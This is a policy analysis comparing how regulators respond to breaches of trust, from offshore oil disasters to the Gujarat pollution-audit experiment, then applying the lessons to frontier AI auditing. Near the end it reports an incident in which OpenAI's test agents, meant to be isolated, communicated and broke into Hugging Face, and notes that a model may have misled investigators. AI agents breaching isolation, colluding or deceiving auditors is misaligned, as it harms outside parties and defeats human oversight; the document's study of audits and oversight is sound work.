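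President Obama's national commission on the Deepwater Horizon spill blamed a series of mistakes by BP and its contractors Halliburton and Transocean. The cement at the bottom of the well had failed to seal it, and the crew misread a pressure test that should have warned them. The commission thought these mistakes revealed such poor risk management that they cast doubt on the safety culture of the whole industry. It also found that the regulator's staff lacked the training and expertise to oversee deepwater drilling. People also had reason to doubt the agency's intentions, because it collected billions of dollars in revenue from the companies it policed.

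The government used all four responses to distrust. It suspended deepwater drilling for several months and broke up the Minerals Management Service, separating safety regulation from revenue collection. In October 2010 it issued two rules. One was largely prescriptive. It covered well design and the blowout preventer, the stack of valves meant to seal a well in an emergency, and required a professional engineer to certify casing and cementing plans. The other was process-based and made the voluntary management systems compulsory. In 2013 the new safety agency required accredited outside auditors to check these systems, and in 2016 it added more detailed well-control rules, which later administrations revised. BP pleaded guilty to criminal charges and agreed to pay about $20.8 billion to settle civil claims by the federal and state governments.

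This case supports part of the claim that distrust leads to prescriptive rules, but the detailed rules may have had another cause. Investigators had worked out which barriers failed, so officials could write rules about cement and blowout preventers that they couldn't have justified as easily before. The British rule on pipeline valves followed the same pattern. When a disaster has a known physical cause, regulators learn from it as well as having a reason for distrust, and in the delegation model that knowledge alone is enough to justify a tighter rule. After a serious AI incident, regulators might distrust developers more without knowing what went wrong.

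Thompson and Taylor link the European Union's 2013 offshore safety directive to the American disaster. The directive extended something close to the British safety case to other member states. Oil companies were comfortable with that approach. In the survey that Offshore Engineer reports, 76% of respondents thought a goal-setting regime was the most effective way to improve safety. The respondents worked in the industry and had an interest in keeping discretion, so their answers are better evidence of their preferences than of which regime is safer.

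### New Zealand's leaky buildings

By contrast, New Zealand's Building Act of 1991 replaced prescriptive local by-laws with a national code that set required outcomes. For example, roofs and outside walls had to keep out water that could cause damage, but builders could choose how. Owners could also hire a private certifier, instead of the local council, to approve the work.

In the following decade, builders put up thousands of houses with flat plaster-like cladding, small eaves or none, and no gap behind the cladding for water to drain away. From the late 1990s they could also use untreated pine for the frames. Water got in, couldn't get out, and rotted the wood. In 2009 PricewaterhouseCoopers estimated that about 42,000 homes were affected and that the cost would be NZ$11.3 billion.

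An official review under Don Hunn in 2002 found failings throughout the building process, from design to inspection. Homeowners lost trust in the competence of builders, certifiers and councils, and in the Building Industry Authority, the national body meant to oversee the system. The political scientist Peter May, who studied the case in 2003, saw the main weakness as a lack of accountability. Accountability requires someone to check whether a building performs and to hold the builder responsible if it doesn't.

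Liability was supposed to help with this, but it often fell on the wrong parties. Many developers had set up a separate company for each project and wound it up afterwards, so owners sued the councils, which couldn't close down. The National Academies' warning that firms may escape damages through bankruptcy applies here.

Parliament responded with the Building Act of 2004. It created a licensing scheme for designers and builders, required the bodies that approve building work to gain accreditation, and replaced the Building Industry Authority with a government department that had stronger powers. These changes mostly increased verification and reduced delegation, while the building code still set the results that buildings had to achieve.

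However, the officially approved ways of meeting the code became much more specific. New guidance set out how designers should score a wall's risk of leaking and required a drained gap behind the cladding on riskier walls. A builder could still propose another method, but would have to persuade a council that had just paid for other people's mistakes. GOBAREG predicted that guidance would narrow discretion in this way as it accumulated, though here a crisis of trust sped up the process.

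The performance standard was also hard to enforce because leaks take years to appear, and builders had sold the houses before anyone could tell whether they complied. An AI regulator that relied on results would have the same difficulty with any harm that appears long after a model's release.

### The Financial Services Authority

Britain's Financial Services Authority (FSA) is the best-known case of a regulator giving up an approach that depended on trust. Until the 2008 financial crisis, it described its approach as principles-based, and it had eleven broad Principles for Businesses. "Principles-based" means that the duties are broadly worded. They can be outcome-based, such as treating customers fairly, or process-based, such as having adequate systems for managing risk.

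Julia Black, a law professor at the London School of Economics, writes in *The Rise, Fall and Fate of Principles Based Regulation* (2010) that the FSA also had several thousand pages of more detailed rules. She distinguishes what a rulebook looks like from how officials use it. Officials can interpret a principle so rigidly that it works like a detailed rule, or apply a detailed rulebook flexibly.

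The FSA could use its principles to punish conduct that its specific rules did not cover. In one case that Black (2008) describes, five Citigroup traders in London sold €12.9 billion of European government bonds within seconds, then bought some back more cheaply. The trades disrupted several markets but broke no specific rule, because nobody had foreseen such trades. The FSA fined Citigroup £4 million under two of its principles and made it hand over profits of nearly £10 million.

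Such a case is alarming for firms, because a company that has to decide for itself what a principle requires risks the regulator later disagreeing. Black argues that principles lose credibility if the regulator punishes nobody, but that if it punishes every mistake, firms will demand detailed rules to protect themselves and the principles won't survive. In the second case, the demand for detail comes from firms that distrust the regulator, as it can when telephone companies fear that officials will act arbitrarily.

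Uncertainty had already made firms cautious. They pored over FSA officials' speeches for hints and hired consultants, who sold them similar systems for showing that they treated customers fairly. Firms that were free to choose their own methods could therefore end up with much the same ones. Black (2008) concludes in the abstract of *Forms and Paradoxes of Principles Based Regulation* that principles-based regulation can help create trust, but only if the core of that trust already exists.

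The crisis destroyed much of that trust. *Sants stands by FSA principles-based approach* reports that the FSA's chief executive, Hector Sants, at first defended the approach after Northern Rock, a British mortgage lender, ran out of money in 2007. By March 2009 he had changed his mind. In a speech on 12 March, according to Katten's *FSA Chief Executive Signals Regulatory Sea Change* (2009), he promised a more "intrusive and direct style of supervision". He still thought most people in the markets were decent, but he now doubted the intentions of some as well as their competence. MPA's *FSA gets tough* quotes him as saying that a principles-based approach "does not work with individuals who have no principles".

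Sants also admitted that the FSA hadn't seen it as its job to question a bank's overall business strategy. It had trusted the banks' judgement on the matter that turned out to be most dangerous.

Sants said that the FSA would judge firms on the consequences of their actions, not on whether they had complied with any particular rule. He also said that he wanted people to be "very frightened" of the FSA (*People should be frightened of FSA, says Sants*). That means more verification and punishment, and wider discretion for officials than before. Pagano (2009), a newspaper columnist, nevertheless read the speech as a turn to prescriptive rules, and in *Memo to Sants* accused him of reversing decades of principles-based regulation.

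Black, who followed events up to October 2010, found that the character of the FSA's rulebook hadn't changed and that the eleven principles were still in force. The FSA had mainly changed its style of supervision and relabelled its approach "outcomes-focused". Nineteen months is too short to test her prediction that tough enforcement makes firms demand detailed rules. The government abolished the FSA in 2013 and divided its work between two new regulators.

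Her earlier paper also helps explain why Sants didn't respond with more rules. Drawing on Robert Baldwin, Black says that clear, specific rules work best on firms that neither know what they should do nor want to do it, because an official can point to the rule. Large banks, like the leading AI developers, are well informed and can afford the lawyers that creative compliance requires.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

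Two new Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, one in Indonesia in October 2018 and one in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty sensor led a flight-control program called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, and Boeing had assumed that pilots would quickly recognise and correct the problem.

American airworthiness rules combine specific design requirements with performance standards, such as the requirement that catastrophic failures be extremely improbable. Most criticism concerned who checked compliance. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long delegated much of this work to manufacturers, and Boeing employees in an authorised unit acted on the FAA's behalf. Delegation makes sense if the manufacturer knows its aircraft best, but the employees who check compliance depend on the manufacturer for their pay and promotion.

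Congressional investigators found that Boeing had withheld important information about MCAS from the FAA, airlines and pilots. In a 2021 settlement with prosecutors, the company admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA officials who decided how much training pilots of the new aircraft would need. Of the five cases, this is the clearest loss of trust in a company's candour. The FAA also lost credibility when other countries grounded the aircraft before it did.

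Congress responded in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which mainly required the FAA to delegate less and verify more. The FAA now approves the individual manufacturer employees who act on its behalf, and it must examine a manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react before delegating decisions on critical systems. Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information or face penalties. The law also made it illegal for managers to interfere with employees who do the FAA's work.

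Part of the law was process-based and required the FAA to make manufacturers adopt safety management systems. Other parts were more specific, including new requirements for cockpit alerts. The FAA separately ordered new software for the MAX that compares readings from two sensors, another specific rule that followed a specific discovery.

Congress kept delegation because the FAA didn't have enough engineers to do all the checking itself. A government that wanted to take testing away from AI developers would face a worse shortage.

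### Comparing the cases

| Case | Rules before | What failed | Trust lost | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Piper Alpha, 1988 | Prescriptive | Management of maintenance and emergencies; inspection | In the competence of Occidental and the inspectors | Process-based safety cases; more verification; operators need acceptance; a few new prescriptive rules |
| Deepwater Horizon, 2010 | Mostly prescriptive | Cement, a misread test, risk management; oversight | In the industry's competence and the regulator's competence and intentions | Prescriptive and process-based rules together; more verification; heavy penalties; temporary halt to drilling |
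| Leaky buildings, 1990s to 2004 | Outcome-based | Walls that trapped water; certification and inspection | In the competence of builders, certifiers, councils and the national authority | More verification and licensing; less delegation; much more specific guidance |
| Financial Services Authority, 2007 to 2009 | Broad principles above detailed rules | Banks' judgement of risk; hands-off supervision | In banks' competence and intentions and the regulator's competence | More verification and punishment; little change to the character of the rulebook |
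| Boeing 737 MAX, 2018 to 2019 | Mixed, with checking delegated to the manufacturer | A flight-control design; disclosure to the regulator | In Boeing's candour and the FAA's independence | Less delegation; more verification; some process-based and some specific rules |

Governments increased verification after all five disasters and delegated less after most of them. They also introduced new prescriptive rules, or guidance that worked like them, after four of the five, though in Britain's offshore industry these were a small part of reforms that mostly moved away from prescriptive rules.

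The five cases therefore support the claim that distrust leads to prescriptive rules only if it means that some specific new requirements usually follow a breach of trust. None of them shows a government switching to a mainly prescriptive regime, and Piper Alpha is direct evidence against that reading. The British government had lost confidence in both the company and its own inspectors, yet it chose to rely less on the prescriptive rules it already had.

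Distrust of regulators seems to matter as much as distrust of firms. Four of the five regulators lost their responsibilities or ceased to exist, and Congress gave the fifth tighter instructions. A government that has just decided its officials didn't understand an industry has little reason to let them specify how companies should run it. This differs from the surveys in which people wanted more control even from officials they didn't trust. Ministers and members of inquiries may know better than voters what an agency can do.

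### Why famous disasters mislead

People remember these five cases because many died or lost their homes or savings, and because a major reform followed. They are therefore not a representative sample of breaches of trust. Nobody writes histories of minor breaches, such as when a company misled an inspector and the agency only added a paragraph to its rules.

Leaving out minor breaches could hide a tendency for regulators to respond to a breach with prescriptive rules. Suppose a country has 100 breaches of trust, of which 10 are famous disasters. The regulator responds mainly by adding a prescriptive rule after 60 of the 90 minor breaches, but after only 2 of the 10 disasters. The true share is then 62%, but someone who studied only the disasters would put it at 20%. Studying only disasters could instead overstate the share if regulators handle most minor breaches with an informal warning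 or an extra inspection.

A disaster also discredits whatever rules were in force when it happened. Britain's offshore industry had prescriptive rules and moved away from them. New Zealand had a flexible code and made the approved methods more specific. The FSA had relied on banks' own judgement and became intrusive. So governments may turn against whatever has just failed, regardless of how much they trust anyone. Cases that started with prescriptive rules could best separate this explanation from the effect of distrust, because distrust should then lead to more of those rules. There are only two such cases, too few to settle the matter. Britain moved away from prescriptive rules, while the United States added both prescriptive and non-prescriptive rules.

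A better study would start from a complete list of the breaches that regulators discovered over some period, including small ones, and track how each industry's rules changed over several years. It would also need comparable industries with no breach, since rules change for other reasons too. For example, Britain had begun moving its general workplace safety law towards broad duties in the 1970s, and offshore oil might eventually have followed without Piper Alpha.

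### One safety system at different mines

Disasters show which rules governments choose, but not whether process-based rules work when people distrust each other. Two studies of Australian mining come closer to answering that question because they compare mines with the same owner and corporate management.

Gunningham and Sinclair (2009) visited 13 mines belonging to two companies and interviewed 151 managers and workers for *Organizational Trust and the Limits of Management-Based Regulation*. One company, which they call Minerals Inc, had an ambitious safety system with common standards, audits and reporting at every mine. Its overall safety record improved. But when the researchers ranked five of its mines on injuries and audit results over five years, the worst performed about twice as badly as the best.

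Mistrust between workers and managers was the most important difference they found between the three low-ranked mines, where it was very high, and the two high-ranked ones. Workers at the low-ranked mines kept quiet about incidents for fear they would "get nailed for something". They assumed that safety procedures existed to protect managers from blame, and they avoided discussing safety with managers.

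The most common reaction was box-ticking, which Gunningham and Sinclair call ritualism. At a mine belonging to the second company, miners had to start each shift by filling in a card analysing the dangers of the job. Workers said managers gave them neither the training nor the time to do this, and became angry if it slowed production. Many miners filled in a week's cards at home beforehand, so an auditor who only counted cards would have found full compliance.

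Junior supervisors were another weak point. They worked alongside the crew and had usually been crew members themselves, so they felt torn between their workmates and their employer. Some had stopped work for safety reasons and then received a humiliating reprimand from their bosses. They could best protect themselves by doing as little with the safety system as possible.

At the second company, which the researchers call Coal Company, head office contributed to the problem. It had left each mine to manage safety in its own way, then began to impose common standards, partly because new laws required safety management systems. Several mine managers had no confidence that head office understood what it was asking for. One senior executive admitted that he quickly lost interest when he read about safety systems. The gap between the best and worst of the company's eight mines was about as wide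 as at Minerals Inc.

These findings help explain why process-based rules need more trust than prescriptive ones. As Gunningham and Sinclair point out, an inspector can measure the height of a guardrail whether or not anyone at the mine is honest, but a risk analysis depends on people volunteering what they know. Mistrust can undermine specific duties too. Miners had a precise instruction to fill in job cards, but found the cards easy to fake.

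The second study, Gunningham and Sinclair (2011), in *A Cluster of Mistrust*, covered ten coal mines in three companies and drew on 120 interviews. It identified six features that went with mistrust:

- an event that workers still resented, such as making everyone reapply for their jobs
- a divided workforce
- managers who said safety came first but rewarded production
- a high turnover of senior managers
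- managers who rarely met or consulted the workers
- resentment of head office

The three mines with the worst safety records had all six. The five best had three or fewer, and the other two, which counted as low performers, had four and five. Gunningham and Sinclair suggest that past a tipping point, workers see even a sincere safety measure as a trick. One company concluded that a mine was beyond repair, closed it, and reopened it with a hand-picked workforce.

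The tipping point is only a plausible guess, because the study covered just ten mines. The researchers chose mines from the top and bottom of the safety rankings but none from the middle, which makes a sharp break more likely to appear. They also identified the six features from the same interviews they used to test the idea. The direction of cause is uncertain too, because frequent accidents give workers good reason to distrust managers and give managers good reason to leave. Managers at the worst mines blamed difficult geology and poor equipment. Corporate managers disputed this, and one pointed out that his company's two safest mines had very different physical conditions.

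Managers at the better mines talked to workers at shift changes, told them what had happened to each complaint, and involved crews in designing safety measures. Workers accepted a decision to do nothing if someone explained why. At one high-ranking mine, the manager had shut down production at great expense to deal with a danger. Closer surveillance by head office, by contrast, often increased resentment and box-ticking, though managers at many of the better mines came to value it after initial doubts.

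Both studies contain much less evidence about trust in government inspectors. The second included interviews with twelve inspectors, but its evidence on this point comes from official reviews. A 2005 review in New South Wales described a "debilitating mistrust" among the parties responsible for mine safety. A Queensland report from the same year found that disputes had damaged trust between inspectors, the union and mine operators. These reviews suggest that mistrust of inspectors also hinders process-based rules, but nobody compared mines that had good relations with an inspectorate to mines that had bad relations with the same one.

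Frontier AI developers may be similarly divided, with leaders who sincerely adopt a safety framework and engineers who regard the paperwork as protection for those leaders. In 2024 an expert panel that Congress had ordered in the 2020 law found a similar disconnect at Boeing between senior managers and other staff over safety culture. Most AI developers are younger than these mines and don't share their history of strikes and fatal accidents, and their employees can change jobs more easily than miners in an isolated town. But deadlines put the same pressure on safety checks that production targets did in the mines.

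### Dialogue in Norway's offshore industry

Norway tries to build trust among the parties into its regulatory regime. It too chose process-based rules after an offshore disaster. In 1980 the Alexander L. Kielland, a floating hotel for oil workers, capsized, killing 123 people. By the middle of the decade, Norway required offshore companies to control their own risks and check their own compliance, under a single safety regulator.

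Norway differs from Britain mainly in the role of the workforce and in who approves what. Workers elect safety delegates, who have a legal right to stop dangerous work. The regulator, companies and unions meet regularly to discuss new regulations and safety problems. Norwegian officials give consent at certain stages of a project, but they have avoided formally accepting safety cases as British regulators do, partly because they want companies to remain fully responsible for their own plans.

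The delegates address the weakness that Gunningham and Sinclair found in Australia, where junior supervisors feared the consequences of stopping work. The delegates have a legal right to stop work, so they don't depend on the mood of a particular manager. They also give the regulator a second source of information inside each company, so the dialogue is partly a form of verification.

Trust in Norway weakened in the late 1990s, when unions and companies disagreed bitterly about whether safety was getting worse. In response, the regulator started an annual assessment of risk levels across the industry, which combines data on incidents, tests of safety equipment and regular surveys of offshore workers. Unions, companies and the regulator all discuss the results. This let them argue about what to do without first arguing about the facts, and it didn't require a new list of prescriptive measures.

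Dialogue can also make regulators too patient, because those that value good relations with companies may hesitate to spoil them. In 2019 Norway's Auditor General criticised the offshore regulator for failing to uncover some serious safety problems, for not checking thoroughly that companies had fixed faults, and for being slow to use its stronger powers.

Norway also had advantages that a frontier AI regulator would lack. Its people are among the most trusting in the world, its unions are strong, and its officials have dealt with many of the same companies for decades. AI developers have few unions, so most of their employees have no elected delegates. A government could give some of those employees a legal right to halt a test or a release and to report directly to the regulator. They would need protection from dismissal to use these powers, and the regulator would need enough expertise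 to judge whether their concerns were justified.

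## Outside auditors as a substitute for trust

A regulator that doubts what a developer tells it, and lacks the staff to check, can rely on an auditor. Developers may prefer this because a contract lets them show their secrets to a few outsiders instead of a government. But an auditor who depends on the developer for work has a reason to overlook problems, and the regulator may then be no better informed than before.

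### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who visited three times a year to measure pollution. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested whether a different arrangement would make auditors more honest.

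The old system already had safeguards. Audit teams needed technical qualifications and had to renew their certification every two years. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed inaccurate reports. But plants could still look for a lenient auditor. They reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average, although a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant in the study, cost roughly 40,000. For so little money, some auditors were probably inventing readings.

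To check the auditors' reports, the researchers hired engineering colleges to repeat the measurements at some plants still under the old system. About 56% of the colleges' readings were within the legal limit, but the auditors reported a share 29 percentage points higher. The auditors also favoured believable results. About 37% of their readings fell between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 10% of the colleges'.

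The experiment covered 473 plants. For about half of them, chosen at random, the researchers and the regulator changed four things:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
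- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Auditors became about 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading was within the limit. Several audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more honestly at plants under the new system. The improvement therefore came from the incentives, not from recruiting better auditors.

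Plants under the new system also polluted less. In a survey about six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of the other plants, a moderate difference relative to the variation among plants. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which had the most to fear from an honest report because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for extreme violations. Honest audits might not have reduced pollution if the regulator had ignored them.

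Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes together, so they can't tell how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonuses began, which suggests the bonuses helped, but every auditor under the new system got them at the same time. The changes also depend on each other. Without random assignment, auditors would still gain from a reputation for leniency. Without repeat measurements, a plant could bribe whichever auditor it got, and without an adequate fee, an honest auditor couldn't afford to do the work.

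Repeat measurements catch habitual cheats more easily than occasional ones. If a second team has an independent 20% chance of repeating each reading, an auditor who fakes one will probably get away with it, but if an auditor fakes ten, there is about an 89% chance that the team will repeat at least one of them. This method relies on having many readings that can be repeated. An AI auditor who gives one overall opinion a year on a company's safety provides far less to check.

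### Familiar auditors and extra paperwork

More than payment influences auditors. Jodi Short, Michael Toffel and Andrea Hugill studied nearly 17,000 audits of working conditions in factories that supply international brands. Auditors reported fewer violations when the factory rather than the buyer paid for the audit, and also when they had audited the factory before. Less experienced or less trained teams reported fewer violations, as did all-male teams.

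These are associations, so some of the differences may reflect the factories rather than the audits. For example, a factory that pays for its own audit may have less to hide. But the finding about repeat visits is a problem for AI, where an evaluator may need months to understand a developer's systems. Changing evaluators often would keep them from becoming too friendly with the staff, but much of what they had learned would be lost. Training would be a safer place to start, because it helps evaluators recognise violations without losing that knowledge.

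Audits can also change a company's behaviour without making it safer. Kristine Størkersen, a Norwegian safety researcher, uses the word "auditism" for a preoccupation with being auditable. She and her colleagues interviewed people in Norwegian industries, including coastal shipping, where the rules left companies free to design their own safety procedures. Companies wrote more and more procedures, partly because an auditor can check a document much more easily than a sailor's judgement. As a result, crews felt they were working under a mass of detailed rules, even though the regulations were flexible.

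The Australian miners who filled in their job cards at home were responding to the same pressure, which honest auditors don't remove. An honest auditor who checks paperwork may accurately report that it is all there, whereas an auditor in Gujarat's new system measured what came out of the chimney.

### Four levels of assurance for AI

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to describe how much confidence an audit of an AI company deserves. They want auditors to verify developers' claims and judge their practices against the developers' own policies, the law and industry best practice.

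AAL-1 corresponds to the best current practice. The auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can mainly draw conclusions about a particular system. At AAL-2, the auditor sees more non-public information, relies less on the company's word and looks at risks across the company. AAL-3 and AAL-4 would require auditors to rely on still fewer assumptions and to cover the full range of systems, decisions and risks. At AAL-4, an auditor could rule out significant deception by the company, including by its managers.

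Auditors need more access as the assurance level and the scope of the audit increase. This can include access to a model's internals, the training process, records of how the company uses its computers, the minutes and approvals behind its decisions, and interviews with staff. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for frontier developers generally and AAL-2 soon for the most advanced ones. They think audits at the top two levels are not yet possible.

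The level of audit a regulator needs depends roughly on why it distrusts the developer. A regulator that doubts only the developer's competence could learn a lot from an AAL-1 audit, because an honest but careless company will hand over evidence of its mistakes. A regulator that doubts the developer's honesty needs something close to AAL-4, which doesn't exist. Auditing can therefore replace some of the trust a regulator lacks, but for now it is least effective with the firms most willing to lie.

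### The investigation at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then let two staff members from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigate. Their joint report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (METR, 2026), describes the terms in unusual detail, so readers can judge the investigation as an audit.

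The investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They examined about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and reasoning, along with more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent each other. They also questioned nine OpenAI researchers. OpenAI had first planned a two-day visit but invited them back when they pointed out gaps in the data.

OpenAI set the dates the investigation would cover and agreed seven questions with the investigators, one of which it had requested itself. Several important matters stayed out of reach:

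- The investigators couldn't run the model responsible for about 95% of the agents involved. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it.
- They had to ask for data instead of searching OpenAI's systems themselves.
- They didn't cover how the behaviour arose in training, whether the safeguards were adequate, or OpenAI's plans to fix them.
- They didn't cover the days after 13 July, when agents went on to compromise more of OpenAI's own infrastructure.

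OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report, except a general description of the scope and terms. The investigators' private report to the company quoted the agents' raw reasoning more than 100 times, but OpenAI allowed only 30 such quotations in public. According to the published version, OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions, except where noted.

The investigators checked whether OpenAI had given them a fair selection of records. They picked 100 messages at random and looked for the record of the agent that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their records were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the message board. Most of the records had small gaps, so the investigators estimated that they had captured a bit over 90% of the activity. The test was sensible, but OpenAI supplied both the messages and the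 records, so the test was better suited to catching an accidental omission than a determined attempt to hide something.

There was also too much material to read in six days, so the investigators gave much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. About 5% of the agents involved in the attack were copies of the same model. The investigators caught it making mistakes and couldn't rule out that it had deliberately misled them. An auditor in Gujarat would have been in a similar position if the plant had supplied the measuring equipment. A future investigation could at least repeat part of the analysis with a model from another company.

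METR took no payment, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models for the work, which it valued at about $400,000. Refusing a fee removes one reason to be lenient, but METR still has another, since it needs companies to keep letting it in. The investigators acknowledge they worried that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders after future incidents, and that this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions. They stand by their conclusions, which were unfavorable to OpenAI. They found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had been communicating, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

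METR wants outside experts to be able to run the models involved in future incidents and analyse their training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. A developer could still refuse, whereas the US National Transportation Safety Board investigates American plane crashes whether or not the airline wants it to, so its investigators don't have to worry about being invited back.

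### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to place outside evaluators inside his company, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to do the same. These "embedded" evaluators would have access much like an employee's, so they could watch a model during training and talk to the people building it, instead of testing a nearly finished product. A few months earlier, four developers had given METR more access and editorial independence than in previous evaluations, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

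Control over publication proved harder to agree on. Amodei had said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings without editorial control. But Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* quotes anonymous sources as saying that Anthropic and OpenAI were both still seeking strict control over publication as late as 5 October. Anthropic replied that evaluators it already knew controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it wanted only to remove confidential information and would let evaluators disclose major redactions.

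On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun receiving employee-like access and would publish its results. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture. Accenture's independence is more doubtful. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic directly funds Accenture's evaluation work and has run a joint business group with it since December 2025. Accenture could therefore lose more than the fee for one evaluation if it published an unwelcome report. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued against embedding any firm that does other significant business with the developer.

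OpenAI named four assessors on 16 November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Their tasks differ considerably:

| Assessor | Task at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Six people work there for four months, studying whether models try to undermine their own or their successors' safeguards |
| METR | Looks for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards, and is due to test OpenAI's monitoring |
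| Transluce | Spends six weeks reviewing how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and similar behaviour |
| Goodfire | Analyses the inside of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

Goodfire's work sounds more like consulting than auditing, since its findings go mainly to the client. The work may make OpenAI's models safer, but it gives the public and regulators less reason to change their minds about the company.

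The terms published for Apollo give it less access than an employee has. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI has agreed not to hide information just because it is unfavourable, but it may withhold some for security or to protect intellectual property. Apollo can talk freely only with employees whom OpenAI has approved. It can't publish what they tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently (Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*). If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain such limits publicly an essential part of the agreement.

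That right is valuable because it lets readers tell a clean result from an incomplete one. But a reader who learns that Apollo couldn't settle a question still doesn't know whether the missing evidence would have shown a problem.

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, complained that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors and OpenAI's willingness to act without a legal obligation, but concludes that the programme doesn't meet Altman's promise.

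Access to employees matters because they know which questions an outsider has failed to ask. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Whoever is right, colleagues who believe the two employees' account may now keep quiet, as workers did at the Australian mines with the worst safety records. Evaluators would then learn much less from employees, even when working in the same building.

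### Secrets on both sides

Developers also have reason to distrust evaluators, because one who moves between companies could carry a valuable training method to a competitor, perhaps unintentionally. According to Reuters, the measures under discussion included having employees watch the evaluators and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

Company observers and exclusivity requirements would both protect secrets but weaken the audit. Employees are unlikely to speak frankly to an evaluator with a company observer in the room. Exclusivity makes evaluators more dependent on the developer. An audit group confined to one client loses all its work if that client ends the relationship, whereas a group with four clients of equal size would lose only a quarter. Exclusivity for individual staff would do less damage than for the whole organisation, provided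 the organisation was large enough to have separate teams.

Brundage and colleagues suggest letting a few members of the audit team read the most sensitive material on site under a strict confidentiality agreement. They also suggest using AI systems to summarise information too sensitive to share, though the experience at OpenAI is a reason for caution. In their scheme, the public could read an edited report, while the company's board and, in some cases, a regulator would receive the full one.

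The last idea would ease much of the conflict over redactions. A regulator could have read all the quotations in the investigators' private report on the Hugging Face attack without OpenAI revealing them to its competitors. The developer would still have to trust the regulator to keep the report secret, because no auditor can guarantee that it will.

### Audit laws in Illinois and California

Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315, requires frontier developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028. According to Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, the act also covers the auditor's access, how long records must be kept and what the developer must publish. Elsewhere, the act requires developers to write and follow safety frameworks, so auditors will presumably judge each company largely against a document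 it wrote itself.

California has started with rules for auditors. SB 813 asks a state agency to convene working groups of interested parties to develop standards and procedures for organisations that verify AI developers' claims. AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors and bars anyone not on it from offering or carrying out AI audits. The register gives the state some control over who audits, but the working groups will still have to decide what counts as a good audit. Developers are likely to want a say in those groups. Their involvement will help make the standards workable but could also make them weak.

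Illinois requires the developer to arrange the audit. Unless officials provide otherwise, the developer will normally choose and pay the auditor, as the plants did in Gujarat. Transparency Coalition describes no random assignment, central fund or repeat checks in any of these laws.

| In Gujarat | Nearest equivalent for frontier AI |
|---|---|
| Plants had to submit an audit | Illinois requires an annual audit from 2028 |
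| The regulator certified auditors | California will register them |
| Researchers assigned auditors at random | OpenAI and Anthropic choose their own evaluators |
| A central pool paid a flat fee | METR took no fee for its August investigation, but Anthropic pays Accenture directly |
| Colleges repeated 20% of readings | None announced; OpenAI has given its four assessors different tasks |
| Auditors earned more for accuracy | None announced |

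Gujarat already had compulsory audits by registered auditors before the experiment, when auditors were falsifying 29% of their compliance results. Requiring the same for AI would therefore roughly repeat the system that failed there. AI auditors may well behave better, because METR and Apollo depend on their reputations among researchers and their staff often care about safety for its own sake. But a legal requirement will create a larger market, and firms that enter it for the money may have weaker reasons to resist pressure from a client.

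American accounting offers a partial precedent for policing auditors. After Enron, Congress created a nonprofit body that decides who may audit public companies, investigates auditors and can fine them. Brundage and colleagues propose something similar for AI. Duflo and colleagues note, though, that the reform still let companies hire their own auditors, and that Congress didn't require companies to change audit firms periodically, even though three former heads of the securities regulator spoke in favour of doing so.

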